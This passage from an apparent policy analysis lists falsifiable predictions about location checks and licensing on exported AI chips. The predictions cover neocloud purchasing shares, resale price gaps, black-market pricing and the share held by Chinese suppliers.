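A better test is to compare neoclouds outside the United States, which now have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, with other foreign companies, which apparently don't. Through the end of 2028, each group should keep buying about the same share of its new AI chips from Nvidia as before. If that share falls by at least ten percentage points more among the neoclouds than among the other companies, ordinary buyers dislike location checks more than the example assumes. Neoclouds' published orders should give a rough answer, though their ties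 to Nvidia could delay any switch to other suppliers.

Resale prices can test the same assumption. Among lawful buyers in Europe or the United States, a used chip without a working location check should sell for at most 10% more than an identical governed one. A larger gap lasting several months would suggest that ordinary companies are willing to pay a good deal to avoid the control.

A year after location checks become compulsory, ungoverned chips should cost noticeably more on the Chinese black market than governed chips of similar power. CSET expects the checks to impose costs on smugglers, who would presumably pass some of them on. If the two kinds of chip cost the same, smugglers have probably found a cheap way around the checks. Changes in export rules would affect both kinds, so comparing them within one market avoids most of the confusion those changes would cause.

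Chinese companies will probably provide less than 5% of the computing power in new AI chips that customers outside China buy in 2027. This prediction is fairly safe because Huawei's total output would be only about 2% of Nvidia's, by CFR's figures. A higher share would badly weaken the claim that customers have no alternative supplier. An earlier warning sign would be a Chinese company making high-bandwidth memory in volume, or Huawei announcing a full overseas expansion well before 2029.

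Gun makers mostly kept quiet about smart guns or gave them up after customers objected, but Nvidia will probably keep its tracking requirement and extend it to more customers by the end of 2028. If Nvidia makes the tracking software optional again because of complaints, or if a rival wins several large contracts by advertising chips that nobody can track, that would show that chip buyers have the kind of power gun owners had over Smith & Wesson.

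The prediction for offline licensing is less certain. If the United States required exported chips to hold a renewable licence, at least one allied government would probably restrict their use in its own data centres within two years, even if that meant using slower chips. If allies kept buying the chips as before, that would mean that who controls them matters much less than the F-35 and H20 disputes suggest.
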